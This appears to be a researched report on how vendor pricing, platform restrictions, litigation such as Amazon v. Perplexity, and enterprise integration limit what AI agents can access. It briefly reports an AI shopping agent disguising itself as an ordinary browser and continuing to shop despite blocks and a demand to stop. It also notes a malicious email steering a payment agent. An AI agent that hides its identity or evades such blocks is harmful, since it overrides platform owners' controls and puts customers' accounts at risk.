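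Salesforce's pricing followed in December. According to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, eligible subscriptions include some capacity for personal agents, which act for one user, and customers who need more can upgrade to the Max edition. Customers pay in Flex Credits for agents that work across a whole organisation. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) confirms that these more autonomous agents use credits when they call Salesforce's MCP server.

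This arrangement protects Salesforce's revenue in two ways. An employee's agent works under that employee's licence, so the agent stops working if the customer cancels the licence. If the customer replaces a team with one agent that serves everybody, Salesforce loses the seats but collects credits.

Salesforce reports that weekly calls to its MCP servers rose more than sixfold in the three months to October 2026, which means they doubled about every five weeks. It had also reported sixfold growth in the previous quarter, but that figure included command-line calls as well, according to Millward (2026) in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*. Salesforce hasn't published the number of calls behind either multiple, and a new product with few users can easily grow this fast.

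The effect on revenue is much harder to see. Salesforce's revenue for the quarter rose 13% from a year earlier to $11.6 billion, but $470 million of that came from Informatica, which it had acquired in the meantime. Without Informatica, revenue grew about 8%. Premium licences, which include the Max edition, increased nearly 30% in the quarter but still made up only about 6% of licences for its main sales and service products.

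Outside analysts are less enthusiastic than Salesforce. Futurum Group calculated in *Salesforce Q1 FY 2027* that Agentforce's annualised revenue of $1.2 billion was less than 3% of the company's expected revenue for the year. A quarter later, Salesforce put the figure at more than $1.5 billion, after it began counting Headless 360 and its Slackbot assistant as part of Agentforce. That is still only about 3% of expected revenue, and it doesn't show how much comes from outside agents. Bank of America thinks AI is still eroding seat pricing, according to a headline linked in 董's article.

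Opening their services to agents hasn't caused a visible collapse in vendors' sales, but this is weak evidence that doing so is profitable. Customers typically sign contracts for a year or more, and many of those who want fewer seats haven't yet had a chance to drop them.

### Selling through an assistant

Retailers don't sell software seats, but they can lose visits from shoppers who buy through an agent. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT, using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for passing orders between an AI assistant and a shop. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* describes the feature's launch with sellers on the online marketplace Etsy and notes that buyers no longer needed to visit the merchant's own site.

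In November 2025, Walmart made about 200,000 products available to buy inside ChatGPT. Search Engine Land reports that shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT completed purchases at a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's website. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive responsible, called the experience "unsatisfying" and said the company was moving away from it. SGI Europe attributes the poor result partly to shoppers researching several items at once.

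OpenAI also retreated, removing Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Later that month it confirmed that the programme had ended, but it kept the protocol and extended it to help people find and compare products.

Walmart's figure is one of the few from a large retailer, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The two groups of products differed, and people who click through to a shop may already be more likely to buy. An assistant with a low conversion rate can still be worthwhile if it brings in enough shoppers who would not otherwise have visited the site. Walmart didn't publish traffic or total sales. Its decision to stop is better evidence than the conversion rate because the company could see those totals, though it also wanted shoppers to use its own assistant, Sparky.

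Walmart then put Sparky inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to The Paypers. Forrester cites a report that people using Sparky in ChatGPT bought at about 70% of the rate of those on Walmart.com. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of a third, which was relative to shoppers who had clicked through from ChatGPT. Etsy is also building its own ChatGPT app, which it expects to give it more control over the experience than Instant Checkout did, according to Modern Retail (2026).

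Both companies stopped using Instant Checkout, which OpenAI designed, but stayed in the assistant by replacing it with their own tools. A forecast that counted only the end of Instant Checkout would therefore understate the supply of tools.

Control matters to vendors because an assistant can compete with them for the customer's attention. A shopper who buys inside ChatGPT never sees the recommendations, loyalty offers or advertisements on the retailer's site. Meanwhile, OpenAI started selling advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, as MediaPost reports. An agent can use a service without anybody looking at the page, so a service that depends on advertising has much less reason to offer a connector than one that earns money from each sale.

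Vendors of business software face a similar risk. OpenAI announced in December 2026 that sales teams could prepare for meetings, draft follow-ups and revise quotes from Salesforce data inside ChatGPT. A salesperson who works this way may spend all day in OpenAI's product and rarely open Salesforce's. If a competing sales database offers an equally good connector, switching to it could be easier, because the salesperson's daily routine would hardly change.

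### Why reading often comes before writing

An agent that looks up the wrong account may give an employee a wrong answer, but one that changes the wrong account may damage a record that other people rely on, and the vendor may then have to argue with the customer and the AI company over who is liable. Vendors can limit this risk by offering lookups first. Official MCP servers cover reading better than writing, which is consistent with that approach.

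Customers are cautious too. PenFed, an American credit union that uses Salesforce, told TechTarget that its agents mostly gather information for employees and rarely act on their own. OpenAI's Salesforce plugin does more but keeps people involved. It prepares marketing campaigns for review and sends quotes through Salesforce's approval process.

Letting agents read data also carries a commercial risk, because an agent that can read every record can help a customer copy them into a competing product. Writing adds records to the vendor's system, so a vendor that trusts its controls may gain more from letting agents write than from letting them read. Atlassian's server follows each user's existing permissions, lets administrators choose which AI applications can connect, and logs what they do. With those controls in place, agents write to Atlassian's products more than 1.5 million times each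 working day. Many of these changes, such as a new status on a Jira item, are easy to correct, so the figure is weak evidence of how soon a bank would let agents make transfers.

### How competition can force a vendor to open

A vendor may open its service to agents even if it expects to lose money by doing so, because it could lose more by staying closed. Suppose a vendor earns $10 million a month and would lose 10% of that if it opened, because customers would drop seats. While its rivals stay closed, it earns more by staying closed too. But if a rival opens and a fifth of the vendor's customers would leave to get agent access, the vendor would earn $8 million by staying closed and about $9 million by opening. It should then open, even though every vendor might have earned more if none had opened.

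How many customers would leave a closed vendor matters most, but there is little evidence on it. The consultant behind the newsletter Alex Talks AI reports that software buyers now ask, before signing, whether their agents can work with a product, though this is one person's account of his own clients. Salesforce is also trying to make switching easier. MarketBeat reports that more than 1,000 customers are testing Salesforce's new migration product, Maestro, which starts with moves from its competitor ServiceNow. If agents make migration cheap, a closed vendor has less time to respond before customers leave.

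A vendor whose customers have no good alternative faces less competitive pressure to open its services, and can refuse agents or charge them heavily. In markets with close substitutes, one vendor's opening should push its rivals to follow, so official connectors should arrive in clusters. A forecaster could test this by recording when each vendor in a category, such as accounting software, first let agents read data and first let them write it. If rivals usually follow within a few months, the first opening in a category would predict new connectors better than growth in the public tool count would.

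## How platforms block, limit or charge for agent access

A company that has opened its service to agents can later close it, so the supply of tools can shrink. It can forbid agents in its terms of service, slow them down, charge them, detect and block them, or sue their developers. More forceful measures aren't always more effective. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order against the AI startup Perplexity, but the order never took effect. The technical block Amazon imposed on Meta's assistant Muse that September was still in place two months later.

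### Terms of service

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. From 15 January 2026 the new terms excluded general-purpose chatbots. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp.

Competition authorities responded quickly because Meta has its own assistant in WhatsApp. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms during its investigation, and the European Commission opened a separate case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose temporary measures of its own. In March, within two months of the ban taking effect, Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. Neither authority had reached a final decision by then.

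WhatsApp's terms affected where people could reach a chatbot more than what it could do. Someone who lost ChatGPT in WhatsApp could still open it in its own app. When a shop or bank bans agents, it limits what an agent can do more, because the agent can't do that part of the job anywhere else.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a program can make in a given time. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service, tightened its rate limits for new commercial apps sold outside its marketplace. These apps could request a channel's history only once a minute and received at most 15 messages each time. At that pace, an app needs ten hours to read a channel with 9,000 messages. Apps that a company built for its own staff kept the higher limits. Slack also barred outside developers from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models.

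An outside agent could therefore still read recent messages, but it could no longer build a searchable copy of a company's whole history. In October 2025 Slack announced a search interface and an MCP server, which let agents look up messages without copying them all. This gave outside developers back some of the access they had lost, but Slack controls the terms.

Counting tools would not reveal a change like this. The tool stays in the directory with the same description, and a test call still succeeds, but a job that needs thousands of calls becomes impractical.

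### Fees

Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, began a trial of "pay per crawl" in July 2025. Site owners can give each crawler (a program that collects web pages) free access, charge it or block it. When a crawler requests a page with a price, Cloudflare replies with a "Payment Required" code and the price. The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

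The scheme targets crawlers that gather pages for AI companies, not agents that act inside a customer's account. But the same method could apply to agents, and its effect would depend on how many pages they read. At one cent a page, a job that takes 200 pages costs an extra $2. That hardly matters for market research, but it would make searching for a slightly cheaper kettle not worthwhile. The trial showed that sites have a practical way to charge, but it did not show that AI companies are willing to pay.

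### Technical detection

Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon used a popup to tell people who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised agent was violating its Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

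The block has held so far. When The Daily Upside asked Muse about it in October for *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*, Muse called the ban unfair but refused to shop on the site. In late November, NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* still described Muse as blocked, and reported that Amazon had earlier stopped another agent, Grok Bot, from placing orders.

Detection is harder when a developer doesn't cooperate. A browser normally sends each site a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity declined to use a string that would reveal when its agent was active and so let Amazon block it. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's agent kept shopping despite technical blocks and a written demand to stop. Amazon's success with Muse may therefore be partly due to restraint by Meta,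 which also does business with Amazon, and doesn't prove that Amazon could keep out a determined developer.

Blocking can also be partial or accidental. According to NDTV Profit, Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not buy, while eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block some agent activities. Target's systems have blocked shopping agents unintentionally. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs, can stop an agent at checkout after it has found the right product. A test that ends with a product in the basket would not detect that failure.

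### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

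Amazon sued Perplexity in a California federal court on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's case page, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). On 9 March 2026, the judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the court decides the case, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Engadget dates the suit to March 2026, but that is the month of the injunction.

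The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction before it was due to take effect on 17 March, so the injunction never kept Comet out of Amazon's store. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause that day. Some later accounts, including The Daily Upside's, describe Comet as temporarily blocked, presumably because the pause was overlooked.

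On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to address whether agents acting for users can legally enter online platforms, according to The Indian Express. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit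 but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case has not gone to trial.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The deciding question in the appeal was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

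The answer depended on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and exchanges data with Amazon.

In this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, and noted that the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user had used the tool to enter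 Amazon's system.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same court. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision as holding that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that a company that continues after a written demand to stop breaks the CFAA. Perplexity had continued after such a demand. But the judges said the earlier case was mostly about authorisation and had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

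The court saw another problem with treating the Assistant's use as hacking, because users who helped Perplexity gain access could then face criminal liability. Under the rule of lenity, judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges also found the evidence of irreparable harm to Amazon weak and the evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might make shopping worse, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

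### What the ruling leaves open

The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available before trial, so Amazon could still win with new facts. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in saying that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic. Cooley notes that an AI company might count as accessing a site if its own servers contacted the site directly, or if it had more control over the agent. An agent whose browser runs in its developer's data centre would therefore have less protection than Comet on a laptop. The claims about phones and tablets may matter for this reason, if the Assistant works differently on those devices.

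Contract law is the other main way for platforms to restrict agents, and it can work even when a hacking claim under the CFAA fails. In a footnote, the judges wrote that the outcome doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites the case of hiQ, a data company that the Ninth Circuit had protected from LinkedIn's CFAA claim because it collected public pages. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

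Shops could bring contract claims against users as well as developers, because users are the ones who accept a shop's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could pursue the shoppers themselves. Closing their accounts would probably be cheaper for Amazon than suing them, and it would deter many people from using an agent even without a court ruling.

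Platforms can also still use technical blocks against agents. The ruling did not require Amazon to serve Comet or any other agent, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later.

Reddit is pursuing a similar case against Oxylabs, which it accuses of collecting Reddit's data for Perplexity. A New York judge largely refused to dismiss the suit in December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*). The case concerns bulk data collection, not purchases for a logged-in user, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about who enters the system may not help Oxylabs.

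### Security and advertising against user choice

Platforms have good reasons to distrust an agent that hides what it is. A retailer can't easily tell whether a customer approved a purchase or a thief is using the account, and it may have to pay for mistakes. NDTV Profit describes a Visa study of 22 AI models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of runs. More than half of those failures were purchases that didn't match the customer's requirements. Agents can also add to a site's load, since one may open dozens of pages to make a single purchase.

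Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps. In its August petition, it said the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents".

But Amazon also has money at stake. The Daily Upside puts its expected advertising sales for 2026 at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay to rank higher in search results. Perplexity has said Amazon wants to exclude Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents had not had a material effect on advertising revenue, according to Sostav's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов*. This is to be expected while Amazon keeps many of them out. Sostav also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents could make 10–20% of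 US online purchases by 2030. If agents made that share of all purchases on Amazon, and advertising lost all its value on those purchases, about $8–17 billion of Amazon's 2026 advertising sales would be at risk.

Supporters of user choice argue that customers are already allowed to shop in their own accounts and should be able to decide which software helps them. The digital rights group EFF defended the Ninth Circuit's ruling, arguing that users operate the browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The judges wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

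Competition is also a concern, because Amazon has its own shopping agent. On 6 November 2026 Amazon announced that Alexa for Shopping would let customers search and buy by text message, as CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports. Amazon therefore accepts software completing purchases, but objects when other companies' software does so without its agreement.

Walmart's approach suggests that platforms can maintain security without banning agents completely. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) describes a system that admits outside agents with purchase approvals and privacy safeguards. Sostav adds that each agent gets a profile linked to the customer's account and that customers can set a spending limit. These controls address most of Amazon's stated concerns about identity and consent, but not lost advertising.

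Amazon may eventually accept a similar arrangement. Sina's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026) reports that Jassy told a conference on 17 November that the company might readmit outside agents if they gave customers a good experience. According to NDTV Profit, he also wants suitable commercial terms. If Amazon readmitted agents on those terms, the block would have served partly as a bargaining position.

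### Entering a restriction in an estimate

A forecaster who tracks a fixed list of jobs can start by marking the ones that need the restricted service. The restriction may affect only some steps of a job. For example, agents can still research products under Gap's policy but can't buy them, and Slack's rate limit prevents bulk reading but not short lookups.

The next step is to check for another permitted route. A shopper who wants a common brand of batteries can buy them from Walmart instead, unless they want to use an Amazon gift card. The platform's own agent may work for a simple purchase, but it is less useful for comparing prices at five shops and buying from the cheapest.

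While a restriction applies, the fall in the share of all jobs that agents complete is:

*fall = s × (p − r × q)*

Here *s* is the share of jobs affected, *p* is the completion rate for those jobs before the restriction, *r* is the share of those jobs with another route, and *q* is the completion rate by that route. Suppose 10% of jobs involve a shop that starts blocking agents, and agents used to complete 80% of those jobs. If 60% of the affected jobs could use another shop, where agents succeed 70% of the time, the overall completion rate falls by 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.60 × 0.70), or 3.8 percentage points. Ignoring the other shops would give a fall of 8 points.

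The estimate also needs a duration. If the shop blocks agents for six months of a year, the average fall over that year is 1.9 points. The start date should be the day agents lose access, not the day a company announces a policy or wins a court order. Removing Comet's Amazon purchases from an estimate on 9 March 2026 would have been a mistake, because Comet still had access that day. Muse lost access on 20 September, so its purchases should be removed from that date.

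To estimate the effect of a future restriction, a forecaster can multiply the fall it would cause in the number of jobs agents can do by the probability that the block takes effect and stays in force. There are too few cases to calculate that probability reliably, so it's better to use a low and a high value. Large platforms need separate estimates because one platform's decision can remove many of these jobs, even if the number of public tools keeps growing.

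When a platform charges for access, the forecaster multiplies the price per request by the number of requests a job takes, then adds the cost of running the agent. If the total exceeds what the work is worth, the forecaster removes the job from the forecast. Cheaper models or agents that need fewer requests can make some of these jobs worthwhile again, even if the platform's price stays the same.

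## Access to data and systems inside companies

Even when a vendor publishes a good connector and allows agents to use it on fair terms, a company's agents can't use it until the company switches it on. Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to check suppliers' invoices and prepare payments for a person to approve. The agent needs access to the archive of contracts with agreed prices and an old warehouse program that records deliveries, as well as the mailbox and the accounting software. No published source seems to give timings for each step of such a project, but interviews with people who do this work indicate where the delays occur.

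### Finding the data and getting permission

The company first has to find out where its prices, orders and delivery records are. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, mainly about software development. The practitioners described documentation, requirements and regulations scattered across sources that different teams maintained separately. An accounts department probably has similar problems, such as a discount that appears only in a buyer's email. In *Scaling Enterprise AI* (2026), a survey of senior technology executives by the trade publication PYMNTS, only 15% said their data environments were mostly integrated.

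The owner of each system then has to agree to give the agent access, and the security team has to approve where the data will go. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, interviewed 20 people at eight internet and financial companies. The financial companies avoided external APIs altogether because of privacy and regulatory rules. A bank with such a policy can't use a vendor's hosted connector. A vendor's own limits on customer data, like Slack's, can also stop a project at this stage.

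Restrictions on data can affect which model an agent uses. Some companies in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues kept confidential data on their own premises, so they often used smaller local models that were less capable than the large cloud ones. Advances in the most capable models may therefore reach these companies late, even after they have connected their systems to agents.

### Mapping identities and access rights

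Each system must also identify whom the agent is acting for. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), two of whom work at PayPal, describe a deployment at a large company in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*. They write that large organisations went from no internal MCP servers to dozens within a year. A team could put one online in an afternoon, and each team chose its own login method. Some servers required no login, while others used one key for every caller. Finding out who had used a tool meant comparing logs from a dozen systems, and removing a departing employee's access meant contacting every server team.

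A server may also have to handle two kinds of caller. When an employee asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent should see only that employee's mailbox. A nightly job has no employee present and uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program. The company in the study sent all calls through a gateway, a single program that checks identities and passes each call on. Applied to the invoice project, its method would work like this:

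1. A clerk signs in with a company account and asks the agent to check an invoice.
2. The agent exchanges the clerk's token, a signed digital pass, for one that names both the clerk and the agent.
3. The gateway checks whether the clerk may use the requested tool.
4. The accounting software decides which records the clerk may see.
5. If the warehouse program accepts only a service account, the gateway checks that the clerk may act through that account before it attaches the account's credentials.
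6. The gateway records the clerk's identity and the account that carried out the call.

These are delegated permissions, which means the agent gets only the clerk's rights. Without the check in step 5, anyone who could call the warehouse tool would gain the service account's full access.

According to Kumar and colleagues, "The hard part was organizational, not cryptographic." They had to get every team to use the gateway, and the company's sign-on system needed a feature that its identity team had never had to enable. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026), a case study of internal developer tools, reports only "modest operational effort". These accounts are compatible because connecting one set of tools to the company login takes less negotiation than changing how dozens of teams work.

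Many companies can't yet set such precise permissions. Chen and colleagues found that only 30% of teams could control access to individual API operations, while most only distinguished administrators from ordinary users. Without finer controls, a company may have to choose between giving an agent too much access and giving it none.

### Describing the data and connecting old software

An agent can open a record and still misread it. The accounting software may identify a supplier by number, while the warehouse program uses an abbreviated name. An "amount" may or may not include tax. Somebody has to correct the records and write down what the fields mean. According to PYMNTS (2026), 63% of executives named data quality as a barrier, more than named any other.

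The work of giving agents access to company data continues after launch. One company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues built a searchable database of its code and internal documentation, but keeping it up to date took substantial effort. At another, document search worked for direct questions but not for questions that combined requirements, regulation and code. Linking the documents to one another helped, though staff still had to define in advance what each search should cover.

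CData, a vendor of data-connection software, reports that all the companies it rates as advanced in AI have centralised their data and described it consistently, while 80% of those still experimenting with AI haven't started doing so. This doesn't show that organising data causes success with AI, since companies that spend heavily on AI may also spend heavily on organising their data.

Because the warehouse program has no API, a developer might write an MCP server that reads its nightly export, or have the agent operate the program through its screen. The export can be a day old, so the agent might dispute an invoice for goods that arrived that morning. One of Chen and colleagues' interviewees said that many internal tools had not yet adapted to MCP, which caused trouble with older systems. Other interviewees had to write adapters because agent frameworks defined tools differently, and several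 said this took a substantial part of their development time. MCP has therefore not fully removed the need for custom connections.

### Testing and monitoring

A clerk has to judge whether an agent was right to dispute a price, and can't run automated tests on that decision as a programmer can on code. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. They found that 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. Testing time therefore grows with the number of cases, and strict rules add to it. One safety-regulated company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues required two people to evaluate each code review.

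After launch, somebody has to trace and repair faults. All 20 people Chen and colleagues interviewed said the hardest part was finding where a fault had occurred, and the logs are often incomplete. But one interviewee said his team usually restored service within ten minutes.

Monitoring an agent can require separate integration work and permission. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the difficulty of connecting monitoring tools to mixed systems and the rules on collecting and keeping records. A log of the invoice agent's work, for example, would contain confidential prices. DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026*, a vendor's survey, reports that 94% of organisations had operating problems after deploying agents, but this figure doesn't measure how serious the problems were.

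### The arithmetic of chained access

The access rates for the systems in a chain multiply, just like the chances that each tool exists. Suppose agents can reach each of the invoice job's four systems in 70% of firms, and access to one system is independent of access to the others. Agents can then reach all four in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, of firms. For a process that needs eight systems, the share is 6%.

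Companies may often need to connect agents to many data sources. Architecture & Governance's *New Research Uncovers Top Challenges in Enterprise AI Agent Adoption* reports that 42% of firms surveyed needed eight or more data sources to deploy agents. The integration vendor Tray.ai commissioned the survey and had an interest in a high number.

Independence is a strong assumption. The same security team, login system or data policy may determine access to all four systems, so firms that connect one are more likely to connect the rest. The single company with a multi-agent system in production in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues had a consolidated cloud platform and little old software. The table gives the result under different assumptions, all with an average access rate of 70% per system:

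| Assumption | Firms where an agent can reach all four |
|---|---|
| Every system at 70%, independent | 24% |
| Half of firms connect each system 90% of the time, the other half 50% | 36% |
| The same 70% of firms connect everything | 70% |
| Systems at 95%, 90%, 75% and 20%, independent | 13% |

The last row may be closest to a process that depends on one old program. Raising access to the warehouse program from 20% to 60% would triple the total, from 13% to 38%, while raising access to the mailbox from 95% to 100% would barely change it. A forecast based on average connection rates would not show this difference.

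Giving an agent access to one system can also make a company less likely to give it access to another. A security team might allow one agent to read outside email and another to prepare payments, but refuse to let a single agent do both, because a malicious email could then influence a payment. Agents in that company can reach each system separately, but none can complete a process that requires both.

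An agent that cannot access one system may still save time if a clerk pastes in the missing delivery record. The calculation therefore gives the share of firms where an agent could do the job without such help, not the share where it would be useful.

### What central sign-on changes

Central sign-on can open several systems at once. Under MCP's standard method, each employee authorises each server individually. In a firm with 1,000 employees and ten servers, that could mean 10,000 separate authorisations. Model Context Protocol announced in June 2026 that an alternative, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, was stable. It works through the firm's identity provider, the service that manages employees' logins:

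1. An administrator approves a server for certain groups or roles.
2. An employee signs in to an AI application through the identity provider.
3. The application receives a signed statement of the employee's identity and exchanges it for a token that the MCP server accepts.
4. The server connects without asking the employee for consent.

The firm can set access rules in one place and keep a single record of its decisions. It can also prevent employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. MCP's maintainers say individual authorisation had kept most available tools switched off, though they give no figures.

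The scheme works only if the AI application and the service both support it and, as Atlassian explains, trust the same identity provider. Okta was the only provider at launch, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes Okta's support as early access. The first servers came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, and the login vendor WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack followed. These services are mostly for project work, design, communication and software development. None is an accounting package, so the scheme would not yet help the invoice agent much.

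Central sign-on controls which systems an agent can connect to, but not what it does in them. InfoQ (2026) cites an article by Ehsan Hosseini, who argues that firms still need separate rules for sensitive decisions made while the agent is running. For example, an administrator can give purchasing staff access to an accounting server, but a separate rule has to stop the agent from changing a supplier's bank details. The process starts with an employee signing in, so a nightly job presumably still needs a service account. Central sign-on also doesn't correct bad records or provide an API for a warehouse program that lacks one.

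### Survey evidence on how much access matters

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. In firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller firms stayed at 22%. Across firms of all sizes, 37% said AI had some effect on earnings, about the same as the year before.

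The 40% includes any firm that is scaling agents in at least one business function, so it doesn't measure the share of work that agents can reach. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any single function. The earnings figure covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, and new deployments may take more than a year to affect profits. The survey therefore confirms that use is spreading in large firms but doesn't show how much a lack of access holds it back.

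PYMNTS found that 71% of executives thought their own organisation limited AI performance more than the technology did. When asked for the single biggest barrier, they most often named integration with existing systems and workflows, but only 19% did so. Jitterbit, which sells integration software, found that nearly two-thirds of respondents still working toward full automation cited old systems or disconnected data. Its respondents could probably name several problems, so the two figures aren't comparable.

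Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 analyzed business customers' use of Claude through its API. Across types of task, a 1% increase in input length was associated with a 0.38% increase in output length. At that rate, a task with twice the output typically had about six times the input. Anthropic treated long outputs as a sign of complexity and concluded that access to information might limit complex uses more than the model's abilities do. It contrasted software work, where the code is often in one place, with planning a strategy for a major customer, where some of the information exists only in salespeople's heads.

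This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Input length explained only about 29% of the variation in output length, and the records leave out tasks that customers abandoned because they couldn't get the data. Anthropic (2026) later surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, asking what AI would never be able to do and why. Respondents most often cited a lack of judgement, contextual awareness and situational reasoning. Better access to data could supply some of that context, but connectors can't retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down.

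### Unreliable models, weak demand and slow reorganisation

Poor reliability, as well as poor access, may explain why agents spread slowly. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the top development challenge. Their data come from April to November 2025, when many of the teams they interviewed used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. They also studied systems already in production or pilot use, whose developers had presumably obtained the access they needed. Teams still waiting for permission might have given a different answer.

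The PYMNTS survey has the opposite bias. Only 17% of the executives it surveyed cited a lack of trust in AI models, but the question was about organisational barriers, so it was likely to produce organisational answers.

Access and reliability also affect each other. An interviewee in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study called it "an unfair comparison" to judge agents against developers who had more information. But more information would not have satisfied a company that needed documented limits on how a safety tool behaves. A firm can test whether access or reliability is the problem by giving the agent past invoices, with every relevant document supplied by hand. If the agent handles them well, access was the main problem, but a connector won't fix any mistakes it still makes.

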